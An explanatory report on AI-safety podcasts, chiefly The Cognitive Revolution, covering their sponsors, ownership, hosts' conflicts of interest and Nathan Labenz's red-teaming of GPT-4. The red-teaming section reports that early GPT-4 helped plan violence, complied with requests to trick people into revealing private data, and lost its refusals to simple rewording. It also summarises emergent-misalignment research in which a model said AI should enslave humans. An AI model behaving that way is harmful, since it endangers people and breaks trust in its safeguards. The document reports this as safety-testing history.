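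He therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the requested action. By that standard, an ordinary episode of The Cognitive Revolution would score close to zero, since Labenz usually doesn't ask viewers to do anything related to safety. Trazzi admitted that this measure could be short-sighted, because a career change may take years and begin with something that asked for no action. He thinks technical podcasts are useful mainly for informing people already in the field, although they sometimes prompt action too. A single count of clicks would not have shown how Dwarkesh Patel's podcast helped Trazzi himself learn about AI 2027. He first heard about it there, then read the report and watched two videos about it before he felt that he had really absorbed it.

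The MATS fellowship notice from December 2025 is the best test so far of whether these shows change what builders do, because its link identified people who came from The Cognitive Revolution. MATS doesn't appear to have published how many people used the link, applied or got in. Even those numbers wouldn't measure the notice's effect exactly, because some people would have applied without it, and others may have heard it and searched for MATS later without using the link. It would help if the application form also asked where people first heard of the programme and whether they had already planned to apply.

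Surveys of people in the field can look for influences that links don't record. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* gives only anecdotes. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, but he reported no such case for Labenz. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was more systematic. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, its surveys in 2020 and 2023 asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, what had influenced their careers. They included employees of AI companies. Rose, who worked on the 2020 survey, said it focused on people whose influences were probably recent.

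The first survey took place before The Cognitive Revolution existed and the second in the year it began, so they provide little evidence of its effect on careers. Related evidence suggests that podcasts can introduce people to a subject they weren't looking for. Among people who discovered effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, through a podcast, about 63% of the mentions were of Sam Harris, whose show is for a general audience. One popular host can therefore introduce more people to a subject than all the specialist podcasts combined, though this figure doesn't measure the share for AI safety or for builder-facing shows.

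Specialist shows may be more helpful to people already working in alignment research than to those trying to enter it. When the host of AXRP, a podcast about technical alignment research, asked people to rate sources on the subject, those with paid jobs in the field rated AXRP highly. People trying to enter the field were less impressed, which disappointed the host, who had hoped to help newcomers. Both groups liked Miles's videos. Very technical interviews on The Cognitive Revolution, such as the one with Curt Tigges of Goodfire, could have the same limitation as AXRP, although builders know far more about machine learning than most newcomers.

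Organisations that recruit for AI safety still don't seem to see builder-facing podcasts as a main route into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that public communications projects are often someone's first introduction to AI safety. Its examples are the 80,000 Hours podcast, the organisation's AI in Context channel and the AI 2027 forecast, though 80,000 Hours may just have chosen the projects it knew best. After more than 11 million views of its first two long videos, 80,000 Hours said that it lacked good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behaviour. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

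An appeal from someone inside the industry can get a quick response. On 22 May 2026, a former Google employee urged laid-off technology workers on LinkedIn to consider AI safety. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* reports 27 calls from interested people within 24 hours. This supports the idea that builders will listen to someone from their industry, but people who have just lost their jobs are unusually open to new work, and a founder with a growing company has much more to give up.

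Listeners who become interested in safety may also find it hard to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other professions called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. A podcast could persuade someone like this to work on safety, but they would still need to find a suitable job. The fellowship and recruitment notices on The Cognitive Revolution are practical because they give listeners a specific place to apply.

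Most builders will never change careers, and would most likely respond by doing their current work differently. Someone who heard Jeffrey Ladish's security advice in May 2026 might have spent a few minutes removing an agent's access to company passwords. Neither Labenz nor any survey of safety careers would have recorded that change.

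## Who pays for these podcasts, and what else do their hosts do?

When an engineer hears about the danger on The Cognitive Revolution and then restricts an AI agent's access, they are relying on Labenz's judgment, so it matters who pays him and what he owns.

Four kinds of interest could affect what a host says. Advertisers can stop paying, so a host may hesitate to criticise them. An owner may control the feeds that reach a podcast's subscribers. A host may also have a dual role, meaning a second position or a financial interest in the industry the podcast covers. Such a host can gain when a particular company does well or when people are enthusiastic about AI in general. A host may also be committed to a cause, such as preventing an AI catastrophe, and go easy on the organisations that work on it.

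### Advertising

In a host-read advertisement, a company usually gives the host a script or a list of points, and the host records the message, often adding some personal experience. The Cognitive Revolution puts most of its sponsors' messages in breaks during the conversation. A special link or code lets the company count the customers it gains from the ad. For example, Tasklet, which sells an AI agent for routine office work, offered half off the first month to anyone who entered the code COGREV.

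Six episodes from 2026 give a good idea of who advertises:

| Episode in 2026 | Sponsors include |
|---|---|
| Listeners' questions, 22 January | Blitzy, MongoDB |
| Disease outbreaks and vaccines, early in the year | VCX, Framer, Claude, Tasklet |
| Olive Song of MiniMax, 22 February | Claude, Tasklet |
| Cross-post from The Intelligence Horizon, April | Claude |
| Andrew Lee of Tasklet, May | Brave Search API, Sequence, Roboflow, Claude |
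| Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, 24 May | Sequence, Claude |

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the most regular sponsor of these podcasts. On The Cognitive Revolution, its advertisements ran in the interview with MiniMax, a competitor, and in the interview with Ladish, whose proposed pause on self-improving AI would restrict companies like Anthropic. An advertisement for Claude also ran in the April cross-post, in which Labenz said he would sooner trust Claude than a human assistant with his email.

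Google also sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, at least in late 2025. The show listed Google's Gemini 2.5 models among its sponsors in September, and its *Always Bet on the Models* listed NotebookLM, Google's research tool, in October. In December, part of its live show opened with a slot for Gemini 3. The notes don't give a price, but they put these products under the same heading as the other commercial sponsors. Google does not appear in the table for 2026.

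The Cognitive Revolution's episode notes are a better guide to its sponsors than its own *Sponsors* list. As of July 2026, the list included a life insurance broker, an electrolyte drink and the charity evaluator GiveWell, but not Claude, Tasklet or Google.

Safety organisations sometimes share advertising breaks with software companies. In the December live show, the notice from MATS ran in the same break as one from Framer, which sells a website design tool. Advertising can therefore give a host a reason to please safety organisations as well as AI companies.

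The sums are probably modest. According to figures Abramovitch used in 2025, the show had earned about $500,000 over two years and roughly 200 episodes. That is $2,500 per episode, or $625 for each of four sponsors if all the money came from advertising. Four seems to be about the usual number, as in The Cognitive Revolution's episode on disease outbreaks. The amount would be tiny for Anthropic, but a company that buys one slot in every episode could provide a quarter of the podcast's income.

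Some of The Cognitive Revolution's guests come from companies that sponsor it. Labenz has interviewed the founders of Blitzy, whose advertisement in the episode *AMA Part 2* (2026) promised to accelerate software development by 500%. Andrew Lee, Tasklet's chief executive, made his fourth appearance in *Three Kinds of Software Survive* (May 2026). Neither company necessarily bought an interview, since both make products that would interest engineers anyway, and Lee had been a guest twice before Tasklet existed.

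### Who owns the shows

*Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) announced on 21 April that Andreessen Horowitz was buying Turpentine, the network that carries The Cognitive Revolution. Torenberg became a general partner, responsible for making investments and helping to lead the firm's media work. Those jobs are connected at Andreessen Horowitz, which has sometimes called itself "a media company that monetizes via investing". A podcast can introduce the firm to founders long before they need money, and can bring attention to companies the firm has already backed. Before he joined, Torenberg and the firm had invested in several of the same companies, including Replit, which sells AI tools for writing software.

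Labenz was a little concerned when Torenberg phoned him with the news. Andreessen had blocked him on Twitter, though Andreessen had probably blocked many other people he had never met. Labenz also thought that some of the things he wanted to promote were on the list of enemies in Andreessen's manifesto. He said in the January 2026 episode that his agreement with Turpentine already guaranteed his editorial independence, and that he had asked the new owner to confirm it. He used several AI models to review the contract, and the firm accepted his terms with only small wording changes.

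Labenz says his contract with Andreessen Horowitz lets him say anything he wants on the podcast. It explicitly allows him to criticise the firm, its partners and its portfolio companies, and to disagree with its policies. He and the firm jointly own the podcast's intellectual property, including the feeds and logos. If the firm no longer wants to be associated with him, it can give him its entire share. Labenz has the domain name and controls the website, while the firm has the YouTube channel.

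Two days before Torenberg's call, Labenz recorded a conversation with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who accused Andreessen of perjury for telling Congress that researchers had basically solved interpretability. Labenz warned Torenberg that the episode was coming out the next day. Torenberg didn't expect the firm to care, and Labenz released the episode as planned.

If Labenz's account is accurate, these are unusually good terms. They should let him keep his subscribers even if he falls out with Andreessen Horowitz, but he would presumably lose the firm's help in reaching other people, which the contract can't oblige it to keep giving. On 14 October 2025, for instance, Labenz and Torenberg appeared on the firm's own podcast in *Is AI Slowing Down?* (2025), and the introduction praised the clarity of Labenz's analysis.

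OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought TBPN, a technology and business programme that covers the company. The programme began in 2024, and John Coogan and Jordi Hays broadcast it live for three hours every weekday. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that it was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* puts it at more than $100 million. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that TBPN expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple it in 2026.

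Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in a message (*OpenAI acquires TBPN*, 2026) that the hosts would continue to run the programme, choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions. She wrote that the agreement explicitly protected this. Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because they were live and didn't need anyone's approval.

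The same message also contained reasons for caution. TBPN's team would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and Simo wanted to use their talent for marketing and communications outside the programme. TBPN would also wind down its advertising business, which would leave it much more dependent on OpenAI than it had been on any single advertiser.

| | The Cognitive Revolution | TBPN |
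|---|---|---|
| Owner | Labenz and Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI |
| Editorial terms | Labenz may criticise the firm, its partners and its investments | The hosts choose guests and make editorial decisions |
| Advertising | Continues | Winding down |
| Other work for the owner | Labenz invests small amounts of its money | The team helps with marketing and communications |
| If the owner wants to leave | It can give Labenz its share | OpenAI's announcement gives no terms |

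The people who described both sets of terms have an interest in making them sound good. Labenz's account is more detailed, especially about what happens if the relationship ends, but Coogan and Hays may have negotiated similar protection without describing it publicly.

### Investments and other jobs

Besides hosting the podcast and testing unreleased models, Labenz advises companies at an hourly rate and gives paid talks. He told listeners about this work in January 2026 but didn't name the companies, so they couldn't tell whether any of his clients had also been guests. The Cognitive Revolution's *About* page links to OpenAI's case study of Waymark, the company he founded.

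Labenz said his ordinary investments are very dull. He keeps more cash than most people would advise, and the shares he and his wife own are mostly in index funds. He also belongs to an investment club with a dozen or so school friends, who each contribute a couple of hundred dollars a month. The only company he has recommended to them is Nvidia, which makes AI chips. The club bought shares, which had risen about eightfold in value by January.

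His investments in young companies are more relevant to safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution, they include:

- Elicit, whose AI research tool breaks reasoning into steps that people can examine. Labenz invested a few thousand dollars.
- Goodfire, the interpretability company, which later supplied one of his guests.
- The AI Underwriting Company, which is developing standards and audits so that insurers can put a price on the risks of AI systems.

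Labenz described these investments as very small and said he had made them to support the work, not for the return. He said he might have donated to the companies instead if they had been non-profits. In the same episode, he said he would like to see ten times as much interpretability work, and mentioned Goodfire by name. He had already told listeners about his stake in the company.

Labenz has also been a scout for Andreessen Horowitz since the firm bought Turpentine. Scouts find very young companies, invest relatively small amounts of the firm's money in them, and usually get a share of any profit. Labenz looks for companies that could grow fast while making AI safer or more reliable, because he thinks checking and controlling AI systems could become an enormous business. He hopes successful investments will show the firm that it has more in common with people who worry about safety than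 it thinks.

This is a sensible plan, but it gives Labenz a reason to prefer safety work that a company can sell. An international treaty to pause AI research couldn't make money for investors the way better monitoring software could, even if the treaty did more to prevent a catastrophe.

Several of the other hosts invest for a living. No Priors is hosted by Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction in 2022, and Elad Gil, a prominent investor in start-ups. Matt Turck of The MAD Podcast is a partner at FirstMark, a venture capital firm that helps promote the show. Interviews also let these hosts get to know founders whose companies they might want to back. Their experience helps them ask good questions about a business, but they have much more to gain from the growth of AI companies than someone with a few thousand dollars in Elicit.

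Latent Space's hosts, Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang, have professional interests in investing and engineering. Fanelli introduced himself as a partner at Decibel, a venture capital firm, in the 2024 episode *Answer.ai & AI Magic with Jeremy Howard*. Wang announced on his website in 2025 that he was joining Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. If he still worked there in June 2026, when he discussed better tests for coding agents on AI in the AM, he was talking about how customers should judge his employer's products. He would also have known more about the problem than most interviewers.

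The hosts of Last Week in AI have quite different jobs. In 2025, Andrey Kurenkov told listeners he worked at Astrocade, a start-up that uses AI to help people make games. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. Its 2024 report for the US State Department recommended legal limits on the computing power companies use to train models. Investors generally benefit when AI looks profitable, while a firm like Gladstone has more to offer governments when AI looks dangerous. Both interests are worth considering, especially since Harris may have started the company because of his view of the danger.

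### Donations and safety work

Labenz has given small amounts of his own money to safety projects. His Manifund profile lists $2,300 in donations since 2025: $1,000 to Doom Debates, $1,000 to the research programme PrincInt, and $300 to *Making God*, a documentary about the risks of AI. In comments there, he called himself a "big fan" of one programme and said that any reasonable p(doom) was much too high to ignore.

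Labenz also donates modest sums to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who raise concerns about AI companies. In August 2026, Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind, said in an interview on AI in the AM that the initiative had paid about $7,500 of his legal fees. The Cognitive Revolution's highlights from that week include a disclosure of Labenz's donations where the initiative comes up.

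Other commitments may influence him more than these donations. In autumn 2025, Labenz signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, though he says he doesn't exactly advocate a pause on AI. He also co-authored research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing begins to misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code would say that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published an updated version of the paper in January 2026. Labenz calls his contribution very small, but when he explains the finding on the podcast, he is discussing research he co-authored.

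Labenz has also advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to safety organisations on the recommendation of outside advisers. In the January episode, he answered an AI-written question about what was underfunded by arguing for more unusual approaches to alignment and mentioning several groups, including AE Studio and Redwood Research. His recommendation could be worth far more to such a group than his personal donations. Safety researchers who appear on his podcast may therefore have funding to gain as well as publicity, and he may find it awkward to be hard on people whose work he has recommended.

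### What hosts have to disclose

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, explain how that law applies to people who recommend products. Endorsers must give their honest opinions and may claim to use a product only if they do. They must also disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much people trust the recommendation, unless the audience would expect the connection. Such connections include payments, free products, and business or family relationships.

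The FTC expects a disclosure to be hard to miss and easy to understand. If someone makes a recommendation aloud, the disclosure should be audible too, so a line in the episode notes isn't enough for people who only listen. When a host introduces an advertisement as a word from the sponsors, listeners can tell that the company is paying. Payment is harder to recognize in an interview. The Guides give the example of a tennis player who is paid by an eye clinic to talk about it and praises it on a television talk show. She should disclose the payment because viewers might not expect it.

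These rules don't require a podcast to publish how much a sponsor pays or to turn down advertisements from companies it covers. They concern the promotion of products and services, so they would not usually apply to a host's opinions on AI policy or choice of guests. A host could own part of a company and interview its founder about research without having to mention the investment, as long as nothing in the interview promoted the company's products. Hosts also have some discretion to decide whether a small stake would affect a listener's judgment.

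In his introduction to the October 2025 interview with Andrew Lee, Labenz told listeners that Lee was sponsoring the podcast to support Tasklet's launch. He promised always to be open about financial relationships with guests, "whether that's sponsorship, investment, or otherwise", according to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript. He then recommended Tasklet, which he had tested for a month. The disclosure was especially important because he made this recommendation in the introduction, outside the sponsor breaks.

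He disclosed less when Lee came back in May 2026. Tasklet didn't sponsor that episode, but it had been a sponsor as recently as February, and Labenz didn't mention this in his introduction. Much of the conversation was about Anthropic, Tasklet's most important supplier and toughest competitor, and the show's chapter list shows that a sponsor break with an advertisement for Anthropic's Claude came in the middle of that discussion. The advertisement made it obvious that Anthropic was a sponsor, but Labenz could have pointed out the connection in his introduction, as he had earlier with Tasklet.

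TBPN's hosts had a much larger interest to disclose, and they discussed it on air the day OpenAI announced the sale. Coogan added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Coogan's first company and had known him for about 13 years, Axios reported. Labenz's disclosures are harder to keep track of because he has many small interests and mentions them as they come up.

But people may also see excerpts from TBPN on X and other social media without knowing who owns the programme. An announcement in April wouldn't help someone who first sees the programme in December. If the hosts praised an OpenAI product in an excerpt, the FTC's rules would call for a disclosure there too, unless viewers already understood the connection.

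## What happened when Labenz tested GPT-4 and went to OpenAI's board?

Labenz's listeners knew for most of 2023 that he had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, he told them for the first time that OpenAI had thrown him out of the testing programme and that he had taken his worries to a board member. Nearly all the evidence comes from Labenz, who admits that his memory of the most important conversation may have changed a little from going over it so often.

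### How a customer became a tester

Waymark, Labenz's video company, was already an OpenAI customer when it signed up in early 2022 for a plan that cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and included technical help. Labenz was soon giving OpenAI more advice than he was asking it for. In the broadcast, which 80,000 Hours later reproduced, he said OpenAI's revenue was only about $25 or $30 million that year. OpenAI had few leading customers, so a small company that gave good feedback could see new models early.

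Labenz received the email offering access to GPT-4, which had no public name yet, around midnight in late August 2022. He was in bed, but he got up and tested the model for hours. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he explains that he replayed real conversations with professionals so that he could check the model's answers. In one, he described a lump of material that an eccentric dentist had left on the back of his tooth. The model replied that this wasn't standard practice and mentioned that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet light, which reminded Labenz that his dentist had done so. It then recommended much the same removal procedure as his next dentist had used.

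When OpenAI interviewed Labenz as a customer, staff asked whether the model might be useful for office work. He told them he already preferred it to going to the doctor. They said earlier models had seemed important to them too, but had then made less of an impression than they expected. Their calm confused him, and he asked if he could join a safety review. OpenAI invited him to its red team, and he put his other work aside to test the model for about 80 hours a week over two months.

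### What worried him about the model and the programme

OpenAI had used human ratings to train the early version to give answers that people were likely to score highly. As far as Labenz could tell, this training rewarded only helpfulness, so the model tried to satisfy every request. It would help with plans for serious violence, and once it recommended violence against particular people. He concluded that making a model powerful and helpful does not make it refuse harmful requests, which takes separate work.

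Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse anything unsafe. The model refused the bluntest requests, but Labenz got around its refusals within minutes with simple rewording. OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce the problem, which worried him even more.

He also thought poorly of the programme. By his count it had about 30 testers, only half of them active, and most knew little about how to prompt a language model. One reported that the new model was no better than GPT-3, and Labenz attributed this to the tester's prompting. For a while he wrote about half the messages in the group's channel. OpenAI gave the testers little guidance and told them not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models. Labenz entered some of the benchmark questions by hand.

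Labenz asked whether OpenAI had decided what the model would have to do before release, and how the company would control a stronger one. The staff said they had a plan but couldn't tell him anything about it.

Labenz says in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that in the end he told OpenAI he supported releasing GPT-4 because the good would greatly outweigh the bad. He also told the company that the model was nowhere near under control, and that without better safety methods the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

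He could hold both opinions because he thought GPT-4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe. He had tested this by letting it write programs and hand parts of a task to copies of itself. It understood the arrangement at once but kept making simple mistakes. Shortly after Queen Elizabeth died, he asked it whether she was still alive. It found the right web pages, searched a headline for one exact phrase, and concluded that she was still queen because the phrase wasn't there. The Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, also tested the model, and he considered its work stronger evidence than his own.

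### The approach to the board

Labenz told the staff running the programme that they had put him in an uncomfortable position and that he would have to tell someone more senior. By his account, they neither encouraged nor forbade it. He then described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard rumours but no reliable summary of what it could do. They shared his worry that its abilities were growing faster than OpenAI's control of it. They advised him to keep the matter within the company by going to its non-profit board, which included people committed to safety. He got an introduction to one member.

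The two spoke around the end of October 2022. The board member, whom Labenz did not name, had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but had never used it. As Labenz remembers it, the board member said they were confident they could get access if they wanted to. This astonished Labenz, who had been using it for two months as an ordinary customer. He urged them to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's safety measures were keeping up. They thanked him and promised to look into it.

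Soon afterwards, the programme's staff called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him for talking to people outside OpenAI. Another tester he had consulted had reported him. He thinks this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build others. The board member then wrote that they had heard about his "indiscretions" from the team and would handle the matter internally.

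If this account is right, the board member asked the people Labenz was complaining about and accepted their opinion of him. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to be annoyed, because he had described an unreleased product to several outsiders. But removing him also cut the board off from one of the few people outside the company who had tested the model thoroughly.

### Was he paid or bound to secrecy?

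In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, the Financial Times gave a more favourable account of the testing. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported that OpenAI had hired 50 academics and experts to test the model over six months, including a chemist, a lawyer in Nairobi and a researcher on technology and human rights. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on it, and most of those Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour.

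Labenz says he took no payment. Nobody at OpenAI mentioned it, and he never asked. At 80 hours a week for two months, he would have worked nearly 700 hours, worth about $70,000 at the others' rate if OpenAI set no limit. He therefore had no fee to protect, but he had early access to new models and a company that depended on them.

Many of the testers told Murgia that OpenAI's safety assessment had been rigorous. Those who worked on security found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months. This doesn't necessarily contradict Labenz, who saw only three or four versions before OpenAI removed him. The programme may also have grown after he left, which would explain why he counted 30 testers and the newspaper reported 50.

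It is less clear whether Labenz had signed a confidentiality agreement. He doesn't mention one, although he criticises AI companies for using them to keep testers' findings private. OpenAI plainly expected discretion before the release, but afterwards testers could talk about at least some of their work. Three days after the release, Welch and Schneider introduced Labenz as a GPT-4 tester on the podcast ChinaTalk, in *GPT-4* (2023). By the end of March, another tester, Aviv Ovadya, had talked about the programme on the radio, in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023). An agreement might still have covered private conversations with staff or directors, but Labenz gives other reasons for his silence.

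### Why he waited

After his removal, Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress. He decided to rest and think first, partly because he could always tell the story later. The board member had also assured him that they would keep trying to make sure OpenAI worked safely. Within weeks, the release of ChatGPT had made him more hopeful about the company.

The Cognitive Revolution released Labenz's first long account of the testing on 28 March 2023. He told listeners how readily the early model would do harm and how little OpenAI would say about its plans. He said only that "Eventually the program wound down" when describing the end of his involvement. This was misleading, because OpenAI had removed him, and Murgia's dates suggest that the testing went on without him. In May he discussed his testing again on a safety-branded podcast, in the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan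 Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers* (2023).

Labenz later gave several reasons for leaving out the rest. He thought it would sound like an attack on OpenAI however carefully he told it, and he didn't want to publicise a weakness that criminals could use. He also feared damaging his relationship with the company. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, which his colleagues were proud of, and after losing his place in the programme he didn't want to risk more retaliation. This last reason shows a clear conflict between his two roles, and it is quite believable because it doesn't flatter him.

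Altman's dismissal changed Labenz's mind. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no details, and even OpenAI's staff seemed not to know what had happened. Labenz thought he could now help people understand the board without making himself the centre of attention, and he trusted OpenAI to understand that this was his purpose. He recorded the episode with Torenberg at noon on 21 November, California time, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes. He began by praising self-driving cars and medical AI, to show listeners who wanted faster progress that he was not against the technology.

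Because Labenz was inside the programme, he could tell listeners that a small customer had used OpenAI's most important model for two months before a director responsible for overseeing the company had tried it. An outside reporter would have struggled to learn this. The Financial Times lists Labenz among the testers it interviewed, but its article contains nothing about the board or his removal.

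The same position also kept listeners from hearing the story until about 13 months after the events, though the podcast had existed for less than ten of those months. In the meantime, Labenz made episodes about GPT-4's release, OpenAI's customisation tools and its developer conference. Listeners had to judge his praise without knowing that the company had removed him, or that he was reluctant to offend it. The board had already tried and failed to remove Altman by the time they learned how little one director had known about GPT-4.

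### What he saw and what he guessed

Labenz had direct knowledge of only one conversation. He inferred from it that Altman had not made clear to the board how important GPT-4 was, and he thought of this when he read the board's statement about candour. But he hadn't heard what Altman told the directors, and he also blamed the board member for not bothering to try the model. He doubted that his complaint had caused the dismissal and thought it had at most "planted a seed".

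He had other theories, which he admitted were speculation. Several directors might have lost confidence in Altman long before. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, might then have suddenly joined them, perhaps because a research breakthrough alarmed him. That would have given them a majority they had to use quickly. Labenz also wondered whether the last straw was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had presented at its developer conference as an unfinished preview. He thought Altman might have accepted a weaker review to release it on time.

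Some of the people involved testified under oath in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Helen Toner, a former director, said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). The launch came only weeks after Labenz's conversation. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said Altman had not been forthcoming enough for the board to do its job. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs before Altman's dismissal. This testimony supports Labenz's main inference well but doesn't confirm his own story.

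His theory about Sutskever has less support. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He may still have decided to act suddenly, but after a year of doubts, a breakthrough is less necessary to explain his decision.

Labenz was most reluctant to make the guess about GPT-4 Turbo, but it turned out to involve a real dispute. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released that model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports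 that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This doesn't prove that the model led to Altman's dismissal. The jury rejected Musk's case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was honest with the board.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Labenz for 80,000 Hours, warned listeners that all sides denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused Altman's dismissal. Labenz thought the directors had gradually stopped trusting Altman with a technology they considered extremely dangerous. That fits both the denials and the later testimony, since a dispute over whether a model had to go through a safety review is about honesty as well as safety.

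### A better opinion of OpenAI

Labenz already thought much better of OpenAI by the time he told the story. In August 2023 he had written to Wiblin that it was hard to imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI, because the heads of the leading companies took the dangers seriously. Wiblin asked him about this on 27 November, in the first part of their interview.

Labenz's opinion had begun to change when OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT used a weaker model than GPT-4, which let OpenAI try out its safety measures with less risk. Labenz ran his old tests on the first day, found ChatGPT much harder to misuse than anything he had seen as a tester, and wrote to OpenAI to say so. He later advised the company to tell future testers more about its plans, because showing people alarming behaviour without explanation could radicalise them. OpenAI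 replied that it had learned from the experience and would do some things differently.

More reassurance followed in 2023. Altman said publicly that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Labenz learned that Microsoft researchers had also studied GPT-4 in depth, and that OpenAI had held back the finished model for about six months. In July, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI and other companies also promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release.

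Labenz also came to accept OpenAI's case for releasing models early. Computing power and data were growing anyway, and GPT-4's basic design was simple enough that someone would soon have found something like it. He thought it was better for the public to discover the problems while the models were still fairly weak.

Labenz decided he had seen only a narrow part of OpenAI's work in 2022, and that the whole effort was reasonable, though perhaps still inadequate. Toner's testimony gives this some support. She said the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026).

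But he still didn't think OpenAI had GPT-4 under control. One of his original tests asked the model to trick someone into giving up private information. He repeated the test with each new version and reported the results. The model kept complying until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused the most blatant form of the request but not a subtler one. He also thought OpenAI should question its single-minded pursuit of artificial general intelligence while its control of existing models lagged so far behind.

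Labenz had tested ChatGPT's refusals himself, but much of his other evidence consisted of promises, some of which did not last. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI* describes the departures in May 2024 of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team. The company then dissolved the team. In October of that year, OpenAI broke up the team that advised it on preparing for artificial general intelligence, Fortune (2024) reported. Labenz couldn't have known this in 2023, but he had given the company a lot of credit for commitments it had only just made.

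In his essay, Labenz had asked for legal protection for testers against being removed by companies for reporting concerns. OpenAI faced a similar argument in October 2026, after it fired several safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make others afraid to speak up, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

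## Do the hosts' other interests change what they cover?

Labenz's work as an OpenAI tester gave him a story but also a reason to keep quiet about it. Other interests can also both improve and restrict a host's coverage, and listeners seldom hear afterwards how they did.

A host's other interests could distort coverage in several ways. A host might invite a sponsor's executives but not its critics, ask those executives easier questions than other guests get, or skip bad news about the company. Even without being threatened, a host might also hold back criticism to keep early access to models and access to the people who make them.

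In August 2026, when Adam Gleave of FAR.AI appeared on the morning programme, Labenz said outside safety testers face the same pressure. They have no contract and no rights, he said, so their main concern becomes "I've got to be invited back next time". According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, Gleave agreed that the companies hold the power. He said FAR.AI refuses to sign anything that would stop it commenting on a model the public can use. A podcast host who depends on access may not have a written agreement to refuse in the same way.

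The exchange also shows how experience can improve an interview. A host who had never lost his place in a testing programme might not have thought about testers' contracts. That same week, Labenz told listeners that Claude was promoting the show from his Twitter account and that he wasn't checking the posts. Someone had already complained about their quality. A host who has taken this risk knows better what to ask about unsupervised agents. In the post that The Cognitive Revolution displays to sponsors, Chris Anderson called shows with expert hosts "Deeper, smarter, more in tune with their audience".

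First-hand use makes advertisements more convincing too. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz read a message for ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. He said he had been an ElevenLabs customer at Waymark for more than a year, and that a clone of his voice had read some of his introductions while he was travelling. This is useful to know about the product, but ElevenLabs paid for the slot.

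### What advertising did to financial magazines and newspapers

Economists have tested whether advertisers influence other kinds of media. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) studied how American publications covered mutual funds from January 1997 to December 2002. Mutual funds are a good test case because researchers can see most of what an editor should consider, such as past returns and fees.

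Money magazine published a list of 100 recommended funds each year. A fund from a company that advertised heavily in the magazine had a 3.0% chance of making the list, compared with 1.3% for a fund from a company that didn't advertise there. But good funds might simply advertise more. Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore estimated each fund's chance of a positive mention with an equation that is roughly:

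chance of a mention = constant + γ × advertising in that publication + effects of the fund's other features

The advertising figure is what the fund's company spent in that publication over the previous 12 months. The other features include returns, fees, size, independent ratings and the company's advertising elsewhere. If γ is above zero, a fund gets more favourable mentions in a publication than a similar fund whose company advertises less there.

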